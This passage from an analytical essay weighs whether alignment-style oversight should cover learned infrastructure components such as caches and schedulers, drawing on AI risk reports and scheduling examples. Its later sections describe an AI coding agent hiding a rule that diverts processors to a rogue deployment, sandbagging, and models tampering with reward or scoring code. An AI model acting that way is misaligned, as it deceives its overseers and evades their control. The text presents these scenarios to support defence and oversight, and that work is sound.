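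The exclusions also leave little evidence to check. A provider whose system is on the Annex III list can claim an exemption if the risk is low, but must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. A provider who decides that a component isn't an AI system at all, or isn't a safety component, doesn't have to do either. If that decision is wrong, a regulator may learn of it only after an accident. Critical entities could keep a one-page record of each learned component and the reason for excluding it, which would cost far less than full compliance.

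The exclusions from the definition of an AI system seem harder to defend than those from the high-risk category. High-risk status depends at least partly on what happens when a component fails, while the definition can depend on how long engineers have used a method or who wrote the code, neither of which affects the harm the component can do. Caches and inliners would avoid the high-risk duties even if they counted as AI systems, so excluding them from the definition spares their operators little more than some staff training.

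## The case for and against alignment-style oversight

Even where the law requires nothing, operators could apply alignment-style oversight to learned components, as AI developers do with their most advanced models. This oversight consists of behavioural evaluations, study of a model's internal workings, monitoring, published risk reports and outside review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a current example, argues through a series of numbered claims that catastrophic harm from the company's misaligned models is unlikely. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the most important claim is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine the checks Anthropic relies on.

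METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed this argument in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Limited capability would be a far stronger reason to expect low risk from a cache model.

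Neither Anthropic's nor METR's risk report covers small scheduling models. Anthropic's report covers two large models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", and eight pathways to disaster, such as poisoning the training data of later models or undermining decisions in major governments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. A small scheduling model would be relevant to either report only as something an advanced model might write or tamper with.

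### Three problems called misalignment

People use "misalignment" for at least three different problems. One is a badly chosen proxy objective, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls goal misspecification, or a failure of outer alignment. For example, engineers who want to protect a slow disk might train a cache to maximise its hit rate. The cache could then keep thousands of small files and repeatedly evict a few huge ones, which raises the hit rate but overloads the disk.

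Another failure is goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the objective is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as competently pursuing a wrong goal that worked well in training but works badly in new situations. In a standard example, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learns to run to the end of the level, because that is where the coin was during training. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent still runs skilfully to the end.

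Deliberate deception requires situational awareness as well as a misgeneralised goal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an agent that has internalised its own goal and has enough "situational awareness" to use the fact that it is in training. Such an agent could appear aligned until its release and then pursue its own goal. *AI Deception* (2025) likewise attributes deceptive alignment to a misgeneralised goal combined with sufficient intelligence and situational awareness.

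A small cache or scheduling model can easily be trained on a bad proxy. It can also show goal misgeneralisation, though "goal" is a stretch for a model that only ranks items. For example, a scheduler meant to run short jobs first may learn to favour one team if all the short jobs in training came from that team. If the team later submits long jobs and the scheduler efficiently clears them while everyone else waits, it has misgeneralised, whereas erratic choices would just mean it had become inaccurate. Engineers would treat both faults in much the same way, by testing under new conditions and retraining.

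A model like YouTube's cache eviction model can't deceive anyone, because it would need a goal that extends beyond its current decision, a way to recognise a test, and the ability to choose its test answers for their later effect. The eviction model compares two items using figures such as the time since each was last requested, a task that requires no knowledge of engineers or tests. Behaviour can look strategic without this knowledge, as when a load balancer learned to trigger its fallback because the fallback earned better rewards. A person could also train a hidden trigger into a model, but then the person would be the deceiver. Components built on language models, such as the traffic controller LMTE, are less clear cases, because their underlying models can do much more than the task requires.

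*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines misalignment more narrowly, as harm from an action that the AI knows its developers didn't intend. Otherwise, it counts the harm as a mistake. By that definition, a small cache model only makes mistakes, whatever their cause. According to the paper, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on given inputs, but assessing mistakes requires looking at the wider deployment. An auditor therefore has to examine the deployment to find out what a learned component can break.

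### An argument for extending oversight

Nobody seems to have published a complete argument for applying alignment-style oversight to learned infrastructure. A reconstruction needs four premises:

1. These components optimise proxies that can diverge from what operators want.
2. They act on shared resources, and no person reviews each decision.
3. Ordinary engineering practice misses some of the divergences.
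4. Alignment methods would catch them at an acceptable cost.

Systems researchers have published versions of premises 1 and 2, and premise 3 has support from both systems and AI safety research. Premise 4 has only partial support in print. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) comes nearest. It argues for mathematical safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical uses and gives data-centre management as an example. Any objection or reply below without a named author is also a reconstruction.

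### A scheduler that starves long jobs

Saxena and colleagues support premise 1 by arguing that a loss function covering every bad system state may be hard to write. Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, adds that rare events are scarce in training data, and that training a model to minimize average loss will worsen its results on those events if doing so slightly improves the average.

This can happen with a simple scheduler for one machine that finishes each job before it starts the next. At the start there is one 10-minute job, and a 1-minute job arrives every minute for an hour, beginning immediately. Training rewards a low mean time from a job's arrival to its finish.

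| When the long job runs | Its completion time | Mean over all 61 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 minutes | 11.0 minutes |
| After 30 short jobs | 40 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| After all 60 short jobs | 70 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

If k short jobs run before the long one, the total completion time is 670 − 9k minutes, so each additional short job that runs first improves the score. A scheduler that optimises this reward perfectly will never run the long job while short ones keep arriving. The problem is even harder to notice if engineers average only over finished jobs, because the average then excludes the starved job and is exactly one minute.

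The obvious objection is that shortest-job-first, one of the oldest hand-written scheduling rules, does the same thing. The fault comes from the objective and can occur without training. Saxena and colleagues accept the general point, since hand-written kernel code also exceeds reasonable limits on delay.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial reply by citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that normally tracks a goal can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. Shortest-job-first exploits mean completion time in one way, which an engineer can see from its name. A trained scheduler with many features might find other ways to exploit it. For example, if the clock started only when the scheduler admitted a job, the scheduler could improve its score by leaving jobs unadmitted. Vulcan's developers saw something similar when generated cache policies gained space through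 false memory declarations.

Engineers can fix the objective by minimising the sum of the squared completion times instead. The best order then runs the long job after 50 short ones, even if the stream never ends. But someone has to notice that the objective needs fixing, whether the policy is learned or hand-written. Premise 1 is therefore true, but it supports reviewing the objectives of both kinds of policy. The case for reviewing learned policies is stronger because it is harder to foresee how they will exploit an objective.

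### Decisions that no person reviews

The LDOS researchers, writing for SIGOPS, argue for premise 2 by comparing operating systems with chatbots. People can often recognise and correct a chatbot's wrong answer, but a wrong decision in an operating system's fast path can be hard to detect and catastrophic. Saxena and colleagues compare learned kernel policies to driverless cars, which people hold to high standards because they are autonomous, even if they are safer than human drivers.

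But nobody reviews LRU's decisions either, and nobody could review decisions made in microseconds. Tan divides a system's decisions into four levels: design, implementation, policy and runtime. Runtime decisions, such as evicting one item, are extremely frequent, and each has tiny stakes. This description fits a cache but not Narya, Azure's failure predictor, which can disconnect customers with a single restart.

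Tan's levels also suggest a reply, because a trained model's weights belong to the policy level. One choice of weights determines every runtime decision until the next retraining, and a person can review that choice even though nobody can review the decisions that follow from it. The same is true of a hand-written rule, but a reviewer learns much more from reading the rule than from reading the weights. Premise 2 therefore supports reviewing releases and setting hard limits on any action that could do serious harm by itself.

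### What ordinary testing misses

Good evidence supports Premise 3. Searches such as LENS found large failures in traffic controllers that had done well on ordinary test data. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They argue that tests alone can't give high confidence, because relying on them means assuming that future inputs will resemble past ones.

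One objection to alignment-style oversight is that engineers can test infrastructure far more thoroughly than chatbots. A scheduler that makes 100,000 decisions a second makes 8.64 billion in a day. If none causes an outage and the decisions are independent samples of future use, the failure rate is below about one in 2.9 billion with 95% confidence. Small models also don't recognise a test and behave better during it, so they don't pose the problem of deceptive alignment, which Dalrymple and colleagues say tests struggle to rule out.

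The objection is weakest where it relies on decisions being independent. Decisions made on the same day share the same traffic, and a quiet Tuesday doesn't include a holiday peak. If each day counts as one observation, a year without an outage shows only that the daily risk is below about 0.8%, and this applies to next year only if conditions are similar.

Testing components separately also misses faults in how they interact. According to the LDOS researchers, one Linux policy merges identical pages of memory, while another tries to keep each page near the processor that uses it. The merging policy ignores the placement policy and can put the merged page far from a processor that uses it, which slows the machine. Both policies are hand-written, so this example also supports better testing in general. A review of a single learned model might miss a similar fault.

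### Whether alignment methods would catch the faults

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal requires a safety specification, a "world model" that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or bounds the chance that it doesn't. In their data-centre example, a trained model allocates computing power. The specification covers business agreements, legal limits on computing and protection against break-ins. The world model describes how customers share resources and how the system keeps them apart. The example is a sketch with no working system behind it.

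Saxena and colleagues cite this paper but describe it as general machine-learning safety work, in contrast to their own guardrails for operating-system developers. They also argue that operators need run-time monitoring even with proofs of this kind, because an accurate model of an operating system is difficult to build and any model is only an approximation.

A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much errors in the world model can weaken a proof. If a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and each decision is a step. At 100,000 decisions a second, the guaranteed probability is 90% after one second, 37% after ten seconds and 0.25% after a minute. The true probability may be much higher, because an error in the model need not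 cause a violation, but by then the proof provides little assurance.

Proofs about single outputs avoid this problem because they need no world model. A verifier doesn't have to model what the database does next to prove that a wider query never gets a lower row estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, and that this gets harder as AI systems become more general. Their methods may therefore suit schedulers better than chatbots.

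*NPO* (2025) is one of the few papers to apply the word "alignment" directly to data centres. It describes a program that recommends repairs, learns from operators' preferences, and works alongside existing software that enforces safety policies. Its proof of concept uses simulated feedback. The paper shows interest in using alignment methods for infrastructure, but it does not show that these methods catch faults engineers would miss.

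The best objection to premise 4 is that the effective methods aren't specific to alignment. Systems researchers already search for worst cases, verify small networks and install guardrails. Many techniques for advanced models involve looking for hidden intentions or reading a model's written reasoning, and a cache model has neither. Studying how a small model makes decisions can help, as when Trustee exposed shortcuts in traffic classifiers, but Trustee also came from network research.

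Operators could still borrow the way Anthropic and METR divided the work. Anthropic stated its claims and evidence, and METR, as an outsider, wrote a separate judgement. None of the production papers on learned components includes a separate outside judgement. The time needed for review depends on what reviewers examine. At two days each, reviewing the 27 or so kinds of Azure management program that could benefit from learning would take 54 days. If engineers retrained each one weekly, reviewing every version would take 2,808 days a year. It seems more sensible to review a component's objective, authority and training procedure once, and again only when one of them changes.

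### Many sites sharing one model

Operators often run a service in two places so that one can take over if the other fails. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation. If each of two components fails with probability 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/n².

Suppose a service runs at two sites, and a learned scheduler makes each site unusable for one hour in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sites are down together for one hour in a million, or about one hour every 114 years. If both sites run the same model and always fail under the same conditions, they are down together for one hour in 1,000, or nearly nine hours a year. Even if only a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the service is down for about one hour in 10,000, 100 times as often as with independent failures. Testing either site alone would show the same failure rate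 in all three cases.

Hand-written code can fail in this way too. Millions of machines run the same Linux defaults, and Cloudflare's bad feature file reached its whole network. Sites that share a model won't necessarily fail together, because their workloads may differ. But a holiday peak can affect every site at once, and an attacker who finds harmful inputs at one site can try them at the others.

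Operators can reduce the risk by releasing a new version to one site first, training separate models on local data, or keeping a different policy at the backup site. Separate training doesn't always reduce performance, as Redshift's local models show. But it creates more models to review, while a single review of a shared model covers every site. A widely shared model with authority over essential services is therefore the best candidate for outside review, even if it is small and can't deceive anyone.

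### AI systems that write the rules for AI clusters

Tan distinguishes making decisions from having the authority to change how they are made. A learned eviction policy makes decisions but has no authority to revise anything, including its own weights. A coding agent that rewrites the eviction program has that authority, even if it never evicts anything. *Towards Agentic OS* describes such a system for Linux schedulers. Separate agents observe the workload, plan, write the scheduler and learn from the result, and a control layer checks their code.

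Deception is a real concern when an AI model writes the heuristic, because the model may have capabilities that the finished heuristic lacks. Google already uses AI-written code to schedule its fleet and to speed up the training of its Gemini models. Anthropic's model Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company merges into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's list of pathways to catastrophic harm includes both code backdoors that help future misaligned models and a "persistent rogue internal deployment", a hidden copy of a model running on the company's own machines.

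A scheduler would be a useful place for either. On a training cluster with 100,000 processors, a rule that gave 0.5% of them to an unlisted job would divert 500 processors, and normal variation in load could hide the loss. No published case of this seems to exist, but some evidence suggests that small forms of gaming can lead to worse ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an experiment in which models trained in settings that allowed minor gaming, such as flattering users, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that calculated their reward.

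A narrow interface prevents much of this. AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg, for example, has no information about which job it is scoring, so it can't single out a secret one. But the rule could still be deliberately made slightly worse than the best one its writer could find, which Anthropic calls sandbagging. Reading the rule wouldn't reveal this. Engineers could look for it by giving the same task to models from different developers and comparing the results, since those models are less likely to underperform in the same way.

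Existing oversight already covers part of this case. A coding agent that writes a cluster scheduler inside Anthropic or Google is within the scope of METR's frontier report, but the finished scheduler isn't. Anthropic's controls on internal use include monitoring and reviews of code changes. For any system whose code an AI may rewrite by itself, Tan would also require verification of every revision, a verified fallback, and human control over the system's purpose and what counts as correct.

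The program that scores the candidates needs the same protection as the scheduler, because an agent that can edit it can make any rule pass. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, combines tests the agent can't see, judgements by language models, checks for edited test files, and human review. It finds that the automated methods differ in how well suited they are to limiting the damage from cheating and to finding every instance of it. For a training cluster, engineers could keep the scoring program on a machine the agent can't write to and have a person approve any change to the program.
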